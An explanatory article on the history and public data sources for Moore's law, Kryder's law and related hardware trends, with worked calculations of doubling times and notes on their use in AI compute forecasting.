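# Tracking hardware trends such as Moore's law and Kryder's law: the public data and its use in AI forecasting

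## What Moore's law and Kryder's law say, and how growth rates are written

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Kryder's law is the observation that the number of bits a hard disk holds per square inch of its surface grows exponentially, meaning by roughly the same percentage every year. It was named in 2005 after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Both laws describe improvement over time, whereas Wright's law relates falling costs to how much an industry has produced so far.

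Public data exist for all these trends, but their quality is uneven. The research group Epoch AI publishes a free dataset of AI hardware in which many columns have gaps, and the transistor series in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) stops at 2021. AI forecasters want such data because computing power has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. This makes it the easier half of their problem, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues argued in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The harder half is predicting how computing power turns into capability.

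### Moore's law: every year, then every two years

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, and his argument was about cost. An integrated circuit puts many components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon. Adding components makes each one cheaper up to a point, since they share the same silicon and the same package. Past that point, defects spoil so many circuits that the cost per component climbs again. So at any given time there is a cheapest number of components to build. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and noted that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the cheapest circuit to 65,000 components by 1975. (Fifty doubled ten times is only about 51,000; Moore later recalled starting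 from about 60.)

Moore extrapolated ten years ahead from only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry on the origin of the law. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he said he had wanted to persuade people that chips would make electronics cheap, and that precision hardly mattered for that. His forecast was still close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counted nine doublings over the ten years, one fewer than he had expected.

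When the ten years were up, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split a 65,000-fold rise since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that packed components closer and wasted less silicon. He thought this cleverness could add perhaps one more factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow, and suggested that by the end of the decade it "might approximate a doubling every two years". The 640-fold growth from chip size and line width alone is close to that rate, since over 16 years it is a doubling every 1.7 years. The Los Angeles Times put the actual average doubling time between 1975 and 2005 at 21 months.

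Moore's reasoning held up less well than the growth rate he predicted. He expected gains from clever design to run out once charge-coupled devices, a very dense kind of memory chip, reached the market. Those chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, according to Mollick (2006), a historian of the law. But Moore told an interviewer in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* that growth had slowed less quickly than he predicted, and that for a while chips were doubling every 18 months.

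That remark is probably as close as he came to the "18 months" that many accounts attribute to him. "I never said 18 months," he said in 1997. Speaking to Engineer Live, he guessed that the figure came from Dave House, an Intel colleague, whose version was about computing power rather than the number of transistors. Moore's own doubling times were one year (1965) and two years (1975).

### Kryder's law: what the 2005 article reports

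The key measure for disks is areal density, the number of bits stored per square inch of recording surface. It equals the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch. IBM's RAMAC of 1956, the first disk drive, stored 100 bits per inch of track and had 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. These figures come from the Computer History Museum's *2014*, an entry on disk density.

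The journalist Chip Walter profiled Kryder in *Kryder's Law*, published in Scientific American in August 2005. The article reported that disk density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. It also reported a thousandfold gain "inside of a decade and a half", from around 100 million bits per square inch in about 1990 to 110 billion in the drives that Seagate began shipping in 2005. Despite its headline, the article doesn't state a law or give a doubling time for disks.

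Going from 2,000 to 100 billion is a 50-million-fold increase, or 25.6 doublings, which over 49 years is one every 1.9 years. The thousandfold gain since 1990 is almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024), or one every 1.5 years. The only doubling time Walter printed was the mistaken 18 months for chips, which the subtitle describes as "a snail's pace" compared with the progress of disks. By his own figures, disks had improved at that same rate since 1990, and more slowly before.

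Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) quoted a faster version of the law, a factor of 1,000 every 10.5 years, which it rounded to a doubling every 13 months. Walter's 2005 article doesn't state this rate, and its numbers don't support it. A doubling every 13 months means a thousandfold gain in 10.8 years, but disks had taken about 15. Network Computing also observed that density was then growing by only 30% to 40% a year, while the supposed law required roughly 100%. BGR's *This Is What A 5MB Hard Drive Cost In The 1980s* (2026) still repeats the 13-month figure for disks, along with 18 months for chips.

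The error makes forecasts far too high. Starting from Seagate's 110 gigabits per square inch in 2005, a doubling every 13 months leads to about 66,000 in 2015. The best disks that year held about 1,000. Even the historically accurate doubling time of 1.5 years would have given an answer eleven times too high, because density growth slowed. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (2017), by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn of IBM, showed that annual growth fell to about 14% between 2008 and 2016.

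### Units for speed and price

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Forecasters measure the total work of training an AI model in FLOP and the speed of the hardware that does it in FLOP/s.

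Price-performance is computing speed or storage capacity per dollar. A typical series is Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), measured in FLOP/s per dollar. A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations at once and does most AI training. The speed is the theoretical peak at 32-bit precision, although AI training now mostly uses shorter, faster number formats. The price is the purchase price in constant dollars (adjusted for general inflation), excluding electricity and cooling.

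Adjusting for inflation can by itself change a growth rate. Epoch AI estimated that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 in constant dollars, but 45% a year in nominal (unadjusted) dollars.

### From growth rate to doubling time

If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)ᵗ. It has doubled when that expression equals 2. Solving for the time gives

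T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Disk density rose by 41% a year between 1957 and 2015, by the Computer History Museum's reckoning. The logarithm of 1.41 is 0.344, and 0.693 / 0.344 gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. For Epoch AI's 49% the sum is 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. Epoch AI also put a range on its estimate, from 36% to 66% a year, and the same formula turns that into 2.3 and 1.4 years. The order flips, since faster growth means a shorter doubling time.

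To go the other way, g = 2^(1/T) − 1, with T in years. Small differences in T become large ones over a decade:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain over ten years (about) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,000-fold | Moore, 1965 |
| 13 months | 90% | 600-fold | Kryder's law as Network Computing quoted it |
| 18 months | 59% | 100-fold | Moore's law as often misquoted; also disk density from 1990 to 2005 |
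| 21 months | 49% | 50-fold | Chips from 1975 to 2005, in the Los Angeles Times |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | Moore, 1975 |

The percentage rise in storage density differs from the percentage fall in price that it produces. Fontana and his colleagues gave the conversion. If density rises by a fraction α each year and the cost of making a square inch of disk stays the same, the cost per bit falls by α / (1 + α) each year. A 41% annual rise in density therefore matches a 29% annual fall in cost, so density doubles and cost halves every two years. The yearly percentage fall in the price of storage is called the Kryder rate. It can differ considerably from the rate that density growth alone would imply, because the cost of making a square inch does not stay constant.

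Nearly all charts of these trends use a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold step takes up the same height: the gap between 1,000 and 10,000 looks as big as the gap between 1 billion and 10 billion. Growth at a constant percentage then appears as a straight line, and the steeper the line, the faster the growth. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows such a line, from 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. (The page also dates the two-year figure to 1965, ten years too early.)

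A straight line on a logarithmic scale can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. An error of a factor of two is barely visible on a chart that spans seven powers of ten, but it can still ruin a budget. Long-run averages also obscure changes in the growth rate. The museum's 41% average for disks combines about 50% a year until 1971, around 25% for the next twenty years, and then 60% after a new kind of read head arrived.

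### Observations that engineers turned into targets

The people who produced this growth knew the curves and worked to stay on them. Moore said in 1997 that his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies believed they had to keep to the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. Lécuyer (2020) argued in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool, which set a pace for engineers at Fairchild and Intel and helped sell their chips. Intel also depended on other firms for materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law across the industry and set up national and international roadmaps, which were shared plans for what chipmakers should achieve and by when.

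It is unclear whether the industry's common schedule makes the trend more or less trustworthy. The schedule keeps hundreds of companies moving together, which may be part of why growth has been so even. But sustaining that growth is expensive. Intel spent about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, and Moore remarked that steps his generation had taken rather casually now needed teams of PhDs. Anyone who extrapolates the trend is partly assuming that companies will keep spending.

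Mollick had a different worry, about the law's reputation for accuracy. In his view, Moore's law is really several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. The 1965 version concerned the cheapest circuit to build. By the early 1980s engineers were applying the law to memory chips, and later they applied it to microprocessors again. These revisions matter for AI forecasting because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers Moore's law as a precedent for extrapolating AI trends, a case where the method did reasonably well. That is true if one allows for the revisions, but someone who had held on to yearly doubling in 1975 would have been wrong by a factor of twenty or thirty by 1985.

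Disk makers set targets too. In 1990 Kryder's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University aimed to demonstrate 4 gigabits per square inch, when the norm was about 0.1 gigabits, and did so in four years. By 1998 the centre's goal was 100 gigabits, which Seagate's products passed in 2005. Kryder then aimed for 1,000 gigabits, or one terabit, which he expected to take about six years; it took nine. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported on an industry consortium's roadmap, published that year, in which density would grow 30% a year to 10 terabits per square inch, enough for 100-terabyte drives by 2025. In 2026 BGR estimated that drives of that size would arrive in 2030 or 2031, five or six years later than the roadmap projected.

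## Where to find data on disk, flash and memory

Two public sources together cover most of what a forecaster needs to track Kryder's law, though nobody publishes an official dataset. IBM researchers compile yearly figures on disk density and price, starting in 2008, for a storage meeting at the Library of Congress. John McCallum, a computer scientist, collected the lowest disk prices he could find back to 1956, and a project at Stanford now extends his list every month. Public data on disk density is weak for 1981 to 2008, consisting mostly of charts and old trade reports.

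### The IBM table

Robert Fontana of IBM presented figures on tape, disk and flash at the Library of Congress meeting for archivists and storage companies on preserving digital collections, in *Memory Landscape for TAPE, HDD, NAND Flash* (2012). His colleagues have updated them since. The fullest edition is Lauhoff and Decad's *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (2024), which has an appendix slide covering 2008 to 2023 for hard disks, NAND flash (chips that keep data without power, used in phones and solid-state drives) and LTO tape (cartridges for backups and archives).

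For disks, the table contains the number of drives shipped, their combined capacity in exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), the areal density, the industry's revenue and the price per terabyte. These are the disk figures for selected years, with 2024 and 2025 added from later editions:

| Year | Drives shipped (millions) | Capacity shipped (exabytes) | Areal density (gigabits per square inch) | Revenue ($ billion) | Price ($ per terabyte) |
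|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 540 | 125 | 380 | 34.0 | 272 |
| 2011 | 620 | 335 | 750 | 33.5 | 100 |
| 2014 | 564 | 549 | 900 | 33.4 | 61 |
| 2017 | 406 | 780 | 1,200 | 26.1 | 33 |
| 2020 | 268 | 1,190 | 1,300 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| 2023 | 122 | 830 | 1,200 or 1,400 | about 13 | 15.8 |
| 2024 | – | 1,230 | about 1,800 | – | 16 |
| 2025 | – | about 1,645 | about 2,130 | – | about 15 |

The density column gives the highest density of any product shipped that year. The price column gives total revenue divided by total capacity shipped. In 2008, for example, disk makers took in $34.0 billion for 125 million terabytes, or $272 per terabyte. This price is an average over everything from laptop drives to data-centre drives, so it is not the price of the drive in the density column. Lauhoff and Decad warn that the average "is not representative of any single product".

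The average price per terabyte can change even when no individual price does. For example, it falls if buyers switch from small laptop drives to large data-centre drives that cost less per terabyte. The table is consistent with a large shift of that sort. The average drive held 0.23 terabytes in 2008 and 6.8 in 2023 (capacity divided by the number of drives), while the average price of a drive rose from $63 to $107.

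One reason to track density and price separately is that they no longer change at similar rates. From 2008 to 2023, the price per terabyte fell by a factor of 17, but density rose by less than a factor of four. In *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, Grochowski and Halem (2003) reported that prices had been falling by 37% to 50% a year, as fast as the growth in density alone would imply.

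Density and price are linked through the fixed cost of a drive. *The Evolution of Magnetic Storage* (Stevens, 1981) explains that much of a drive's cost is for the hardware that supports and moves the disks, and that higher density spreads this cost over more data. Putting more disks in each drive also spreads the cost, without any change in density. That probably accounts for part of the gap since 2008, though the table can't show how much. The price column is therefore a better source for the cost of storage than an estimate based on density.

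The density column is inconsistent across years. For 2019 and 2020, the best value comes from 2.5-inch drives with shingled recording, which overlaps the tracks like roof tiles. From 2022, Lauhoff and Decad list separate figures for conventional and shingled drives, which were 1,200 and 1,400 in 2023. Using the higher figure fits their "best product" rule. With the conventional figure, density is no higher in 2023 than in 2017.

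For flash, the table counts all NAND chips, including those in memory cards and USB sticks. Density rose from 200 gigabits per square inch in 2008 to 9,806 in 2023, and the price fell from $3,333 per terabyte to $50. David Rosenthal, an engineer who follows these meetings, noted in his blog post *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) that much of the gain came from stacking cells vertically and storing several bits in each. Density is a poor guide to cost when comparing different technologies. In 2025 flash held nearly nine times as many bits per square inch as disk but cost more than four times as much per terabyte.

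Tape prices need more care, because they assume that users compress their data. Fontana had put tape at $93 per terabyte for 2008. In the 2024 table the price for the same year is $36.20, lower by a factor of about 2.5. The tape price also covers cartridges only, leaving out the machines that read them. Disk and flash get no such allowance for compression, so the table flatters tape. (The researchers who now produce the slides work in IBM's tape business.)

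Lauhoff and Decad credit "publicly available sources" but don't name the ones behind the disk and flash figures. The abstract of an earlier paper by Fontana and Decad, which Pelletier (2017) reprinted in *Moore's Law Realities for Recording Systems and Memory Storage Components*, mentions industry reporting and is no more specific. Redoing the division reproduces every disk price in the table to within about 2%, but outsiders can't check the inputs.

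The full table last appeared in the 2024 slides. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) replaced it with charts and a short summary, and their 2026 edition has the same format. The summaries still include density, price and capacity shipped for the latest year, so anyone can add that year to those three columns. Multiplying capacity by price also gives a rough revenue figure, about $25 billion for 2025 (1,645 million terabytes at $15 each), but the number of drives can't be worked out from the summaries.

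Some of the summary figures look doubtful. The 2024 summary lists disk shipments of 1,230 exabytes for 2023, but the full table lists 830. The table's figure for 2022 is 1,233, so someone may have copied the wrong year. The 2025 summary lists 1,230 again for 2024, which may be correct but is worth confirming before use. The 2026 slides list flash at about $66 per terabyte on one page and about $70 on another.

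The 2025 prices also went out of date quickly. Rosenthal cautioned that the March 2026 meeting was too early to show AI's full effect on storage costs. By July, StoreHub (2026), a US storage research project, called the 2025–2026 rise in memory and storage prices the sharpest on record.

### Disk density before 2008

There doesn't seem to be a single public table of disk density from 1956 to the present. For the first quarter-century, though, there is a very good one. Harker, Brede and colleagues (1981), in *A Quarter Century of Disk File Innovation*, listed eleven IBM drives by the year each first shipped:

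| First shipped | IBM model | Bits per inch of track | Tracks per inch | Density (megabits per square inch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 350 (RAMAC) | 100 | 20 | 0.002 |
| 1961 | 1405 | 220 | 40 | 0.009 |
| 1962 | 1301 | 520 | 50 | 0.026 |
| 1963 | 1311 | 1,025 | 50 | 0.051 |
| 1966 | 2314 | 2,200 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1971 | 3330 | 4,040 | 192 | 0.78 |
| 1973 | 3340 | 5,636 | 300 | 1.69 |
| 1976 | 3350 | 6,425 | 478 | 3.07 |
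| 1979 | 3310 | 8,530 | 450 | 3.8 |
| 1979 | 3370 | 12,134 | 635 | 7.8 |
| 1981 | 3380 | 15,200 | over 800 | over 12 |

The table includes both factors, so a reader can multiply them to check the density. Stevens gave matching values for five of the drives, but in the same issue of the same IBM journal, so this hardly counts as independent confirmation. All eleven drives are IBM's, and another company may have shipped a denser one in a given year. Matching the "best product" rule of the later IBM table would also mean dropping the 3310, since the denser 3370 shipped in the same year.

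The starting date varies between sources. The Computer History Museum dates the RAMAC to 1956, whereas Harker and colleagues use 1957, the year it first shipped. The one-year difference has little effect on a growth rate calculated over seventy years, but it matters for one calculated over the first five.

These densities are also maximums. On the RAMAC every track held the same number of characters, so only the innermost and shortest track reached 100 bits per inch, as Stevens pointed out. Multiplying the density by the area of the disks would overstate the machine's capacity.

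Density rose about 32,000-fold in the 27 years between the 3380 and the first year of the later IBM table, but the public sources for that period are mostly charts. Grochowski and Halem plotted IBM's drives from 1956 to the early 2000s, when density was doubling every year. By 2003 density had risen about 35 million-fold in total, to roughly 70 gigabits per square inch. StorageNewsletter reprinted a similar IBM chart covering 1957 to 2010.

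Software can turn the points on such charts back into numbers, but only approximately. The vertical axis of Grochowski and Halem's chart spans nine powers of ten, so misplacing a point by 1% of the chart's height changes its value by about 23%. An error of that size is tolerable for a trend over several decades, but too large for comparing one year with the next.

Trade directories are slower to work through but more precise. Disk/Trend (1990), an industry report that survives as scanned pages, has a specification sheet for each drive that lists its capacity, recording density and first customer shipment date. Someone could build a table from such reports by picking the densest drive shipped each year. The shipment dates matter because the 1990 report includes drives not due to ship until March 1991.

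*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* uses data that Koh and Magee assembled in 2006. The data go back more than a hundred years in many cases, but many years are missing. Their measure is information stored per unit of volume rather than per square inch, so a drive that packs its disks closer together scores higher even if each square inch holds no more than before.

Recent density figures are getting harder to obtain from disk makers. Manufacturers used to publicize each new record, but Gardner (2022), in *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?*, found that all of them had stopped. Some figures still appeared in data sheets, and more often in manuals for companies that build drives into their products. Toshiba apparently published none. For most people, the IBM slides are now the practical way to extend a density series.

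### Prices since 1956

McCallum, who taught at the National University of Singapore around 2000, kept two price tables on a personal website, one for disks starting in 1956 and one for computer memory starting in 1957. For disks, McCallum looked for the lowest price per unit of capacity at each date, but also included floppy drives, which cost more per megabyte, because they made disk storage affordable to ordinary buyers.

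The result is a price that one customer could have paid for one product, whereas IBM's figure is an average across all customers and products. Either could be lower, since large buyers get discounts but also buy expensive models. The two series can show similar trends at different levels, so a forecaster who switches from one to the other partway through a trend line should adjust for the difference.

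Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) is the easiest copy of the disk table to use. It lists prices in constant 2020 dollars per terabyte, with ten annual values before 1980 and one for every year from 1980 to 2023. The dataset's May 2026 update date reflects new inflation figures, but the disk prices still end in 2023. McCallum still holds the copyright.

Many other charts use data from the same tables. Ray Kurzweil's *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar* lists McCallum's disk prices among its sources. The research group AI Impacts relied on the memory table for Bergal's *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (2020). (DRAM is a computer's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.) Charts of storage prices may therefore agree only because they share a source.

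Bergal found one outside check on McCallum's data, a series from the market research firm Objective Analysis. It showed DRAM prices falling by 12% a year from 2010, compared with 15% in McCallum's data. Bergal calculated that prices would take 18.5 years to fall tenfold at the first rate and 14 years at the second. Both series show that progress had slowed, but the choice between them would noticeably change a forecast that runs for a decade or more.

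Data kept on a private website can easily be lost. When AI Impacts listed public collections of hardware figures, McCallum's separate dataset on computing performance no longer loaded, and neither did two collections by other people. McCallum's price tables are still available because the Internet Archive kept copies and David Shim of Stanford's DAM project took them up.

Shim's *Memory Prices* page at Stanford is now the most useful single source on storage prices. It uses McCallum's tables up to 2024 and then monthly prices from Keepa, a service that tracks Amazon prices. The monthly disk figure is the price of the cheapest new consumer drive that Amazon itself sells, and the DRAM figure is the price of the cheapest new consumer memory module. The charts can show prices in constant 2024 dollars, but the downloadable file is in nominal dollars, so its values need adjusting for inflation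 before comparison with those from Our World in Data.

Each row of the file gives one price, with its date, source, product and, for recent months, the number of listings Shim compared. Readers can therefore trace a strange value to a particular product, which they can't do with the IBM slides. The capacity column gives the capacity of whichever product was cheapest per gigabyte, so it doesn't show how large disks have become.

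These are retail asking prices. Companies that buy storage in bulk negotiate contracts, and contract prices may change earlier or later than prices on Amazon. The Stanford disk series also leaves out drives made for data centres, which are mostly what an AI company would buy. The series is good evidence of how storage prices have changed over decades, but weaker evidence of what a data centre pays this year.

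Flash has a much shorter record. Shim found no equivalent of McCallum's tables for it, so the Stanford series starts in 2010 with four approximate values. It becomes monthly only in 2016, when it begins to follow the cheapest consumer solid-state drive with a fast NVMe connection. IBM's flash prices begin in 2008 and cover every chip shipped, so they are the better choice for the period before 2016.

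Wright's *Price indexes for computer processors and memory chips*, a table in the reference work Historical Statistics of the United States, is a more academic source for memory prices before the personal computer era. It covers 1951 to 1996 and has separate columns for several kinds of memory chip. The indexes show how prices changed relative to a base year, not the dollar price of a megabyte.

### Paid data, and memory with no public price

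The industry's own detailed figures are for sale. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, publishes monthly data sheets on DRAM and flash and a regular analysis of the memory used in AI chips. It also charges for old data. *Specialty DRAM Price June 2014* (2014) was still on offer in 2026 as part of a $15,000 membership. TrendFocus, which counts disk shipments, and TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, also charge for their full reports. Trade news sites often repeat a headline number from these firms, which can help to check a single year, but these numbers rarely form a series.

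High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has no open-market price to look up, even with a subscription, because its makers sell it only to companies that build AI chips, under confidential contracts. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips placed next to an AI chip, which needs to read data far faster than ordinary memory can supply it.

The available figures on the cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are estimates. Stanford lists a few prices per gigabyte for each generation of HBM, from analysts at TrendForce and SemiAnalysis. It also includes Epoch AI's quarterly model of the components of an AI chip's cost, including HBM, the processor and packaging. Epoch AI averages over chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighted by how many each produces, and doesn't publish a breakdown by company.

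For AI forecasting, this is the most serious gap in the storage data, because AI chips depend on HBM. Ordinary DRAM prices are a poor substitute in a forecast. In the years before the 2026 price rises, standard memory got cheaper per gigabyte while HBM got more expensive, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture.

### The sources compared

| Source | Quantity | Years | Last update | Licence | Download |
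|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauhoff and Decad (IBM) | Shipments, density, revenue and price of disk, flash and tape | 2008–2023 | April 2024 | IBM copyright | PDF slides with full table |
| Lauhoff and Shahidi (IBM) | The same, without units or revenue | Charts to 2025; figures for the latest year | March 2026 | None stated | PDF slides |
| Harker and colleagues | Density of eleven IBM disk drives | 1957–1981 | 1981 | IBM copyright | Scanned PDF with table |
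| Grochowski and Halem | Disk density and price | Density from 1956, price from about 1980, to the early 2000s | 2003 | IBM copyright | PDF, charts only |
| McCallum | Lowest disk and memory prices, nominal | Disk from 1956, memory from 1957 | 2024 | McCallum's copyright | Excel file; copies in the Internet Archive |
| Our World in Data | McCallum's disk prices in constant dollars | 1956–2023 | May 2026 (inflation figures only) | McCallum's copyright | CSV |
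| Stanford | Lowest retail prices of disk, DRAM and flash; HBM estimates | Disk from 1956, DRAM from 1957, flash from 2010 | Monthly; HBM quarterly | None stated overall; Epoch AI's figures are CC-BY | CSV |
| TrendForce | DRAM and flash market data; HBM analysis | At least 2014 to the present | Monthly | Paid membership | Excel and PDF, members only |

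## Where to find data on transistors and processors

The only free list of transistor counts described here that reaches 2026 is in a Wikipedia article, which volunteers edit. The tidier datasets end in 2014 and 2021. All of them show a doubling roughly every two years, so the choice hardly matters for a trend over several decades. It does matter a great deal for the past few years, because the newest AI chips put several pieces of silicon in one package, and the growth rate depends on whether these count as one chip.

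### Lists of transistor counts

Wikipedia's list of transistor counts runs from 1970 to Nvidia's 2026 chips, with separate tables for processors, GPUs, memory chips and manufacturing processes. Most processor rows include the designer, the year, the process and the area of silicon. The figures come from company announcements, data sheets and the technical press, so the reliability of each row depends on the source it cites. Many rows lack an area, and editors have marked a few as needing a check or a citation. The CC BY-SA licence allows reuse, but the list is a web page, not a data file. Alves (2020), in *Trends in Computing*, converted it to a CSV file, which is now six years old.

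Many charts of Moore's law use a smaller dataset kept by Karl Rupp, a computational scientist. Geerolf, in *Microprocessor Trend Data*, counted 100 transistor figures in it, along with figures for clock frequency, power, number of cores and speed on a single task. The latest edition covers the 50 years to 2021. Rupp publishes the files on GitHub under a CC BY licence, which requires only credit. The research archive Zenodo holds an earlier edition, *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), for anyone who needs to cite a version that won't change.

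Rupp read the older half of this dataset off a well-known chart by Mark Horowitz and others that ended in 2010, using a program called g3data. He then added newer server chips from AMD, Intel and IBM. The Our World in Data series, which uses his files, starts at 2,308 transistors rather than the roughly 2,300 of the Intel 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor, probably because that value was read off the chart.

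Our World in Data keeps only the highest transistor count for each year, though its article about the chart wrongly calls the figures averages. The chart was still online in May 2026, but the data had not changed since March 2023. *What is Moore's Law?* (Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the site's own work under CC BY and leaves other people's data under the original terms. Rupp's data is also under CC BY.

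CPU DB, from Stanford University, has far more detail. It contained 790 processors from 17 manufacturers when Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues announced it in *CPU DB* (2012). Each entry has fields for the release date, transistor count, area, voltage, power and benchmark scores, among others. The data end in 2014, according to *iLORE* (Furman, 2021). Furman could still download the CSV files in 2021, but joining them into one table took some work. Horowitz also co-wrote the CPU DB article, so agreement between CPU DB and the older half of Rupp's series does little to confirm either.

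These lists are getting harder to extend because chipmakers disclose less. Rupp noted in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* in 2018 that Intel had stopped releasing transistor counts. Furman found that AMD's product data often lacked them too, and went back only about five years. Recent lists therefore depend on companies that still advertise their counts, such as Nvidia and Apple. Companies are presumably more eager to advertise large counts than small ones, which may bias the recent trend upwards.

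### Measured speed and energy use

A transistor count is a poor guide to speed. Danowitz and colleagues compared processors after removing the effect of faster transistors, and found that performance rose with the number of transistors to the power of 0.37, so doubling the transistors made a processor only about 29% faster. GPUs gain more speed from extra transistors because they can use them to run many calculations at once, but a data series that measures speed directly is still a better source for speed trends.

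The longest-running dataset on large machines is the Top500, a ranking of the 500 fastest supercomputers that has appeared every June and November since 1993. It ranks them using LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations. Each entry lists Rmax, the speed achieved in the test, and Rpeak, the machine's theoretical maximum. Every edition is available as an Excel or XML file, and Furman found that these files needed little correction. Our World in Data also has a chart of the fastest machine over time.

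The Top500 has two drawbacks for AI forecasting. Its LINPACK benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses much shorter ones. The list also measures whole machines, so its trend reflects bigger budgets as well as better chips. *Supercomputer trend data* (Hatfield, 2019) shows the number of cores in the top machine rising from 140 in Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel to 10.6 million in China's Sunway TaihuLight. Much of that 76,000-fold rise came from buying more processors and counting smaller cores rather than from improvements in the chips.

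Koomey's law describes the energy efficiency of computing. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Efficiency grows about 83-fold in a decade at the first rate but only 14-fold at the second. The slowdown matters for AI because electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run.

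The voltage figures in CPU DB suggest why progress slowed. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy. Danowitz and colleagues found that voltages fell steadily during the 1990s, but more slowly from the 130-nanometre generation, which reached the market in about 2001.

The Green500 is the easiest way to follow energy efficiency today. It has re-ranked the Top500 machines by FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as FLOP per joule, since November 2006. The organisers tightened the rules for measuring power in June 2013, so a jump around that date may not reflect a real change in efficiency. The list covers only supercomputers, whereas Koomey's figures average over many kinds of computer.

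| Source | What it covers | Years | Last update | Licence | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Processors, GPUs, memory chips and processes | 1970–2026 | 2026 | CC BY-SA | Web page |
| Rupp | About 100 processors | 1971–2021 | "50 Years" edition | CC BY | Data files on GitHub |
| Our World in Data | Highest count per year, from Rupp | 1971–2021 | March 2023 | CC BY | CSV |
| Danowitz and colleagues | 790 processors at launch | 1971–2014 | Data end in 2014 | Described as open | CSV |
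| Top500 | Speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Since 1993 | Every June and November | Free to download | Excel, XML |
| Green500 | FLOP/s per watt of the same machines | Since 2006 | Every June and November | Free to download | Excel, XML |

### A worked example: from the Intel 4004 to Nvidia's B200

The Intel 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. The count grew by a factor of about 90 million, which is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every 2.0 years on average.

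The starting figure is slightly uncertain. Wikipedia's table lists 2,250 transistors for the 4004, but using that number changes the doubling time by less than a day. The table also lists the 208 billion figure under "GB200", Nvidia's name for a larger module that contains two B200s and a separate processor, but 208 billion is the count for a single B200.

TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* did a similar check for 2020. Doubling the 4004's transistor count every two years gives about 54 billion, and Nvidia's A100, released that year, had 54.2 billion.

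The two checks measure different things, though. The A100 is a single die, meaning one piece of silicon. The B200 is two dies joined in one package so that they work as one chip. Counting by package and counting by die therefore give different growth rates:

| Nvidia chip | Year | Main dies | Transistors per package (billion) | Transistors per die (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
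| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 208 | 104 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 | at most 168 |

From the H100 to the B200 the count rose 2.6-fold per package but only 1.3-fold per die. If both rates continued, the count would double every 1.5 years per package and every 5.3 years per die. Two years is too short a period for a trend, but the longer comparison points the same way. Between 2020 and 2026 the count per package doubled every 2.3 years, while the count per die took at least 3.7. (Rubin's total includes two small extra dies for input and output, so its main dies have somewhat fewer than 168 billion each.)

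Nvidia joined two dies because a single die could not get much bigger. The machines that print chips can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at a time, and the A100 and H100 were already close to that limit. A die at the limit can gain transistors only if they get smaller or sit closer together.

Counting transistors per die instead of per package hardly affects the long-run trend. Using 104 billion instead of 208 billion removes one doubling out of 26, which makes the average doubling time 2.1 years instead of 2.0. The package count is the better measure of what a buyer gets in one chip, but for tracking how fast manufacturing is improving, the die count is better and density is better still.

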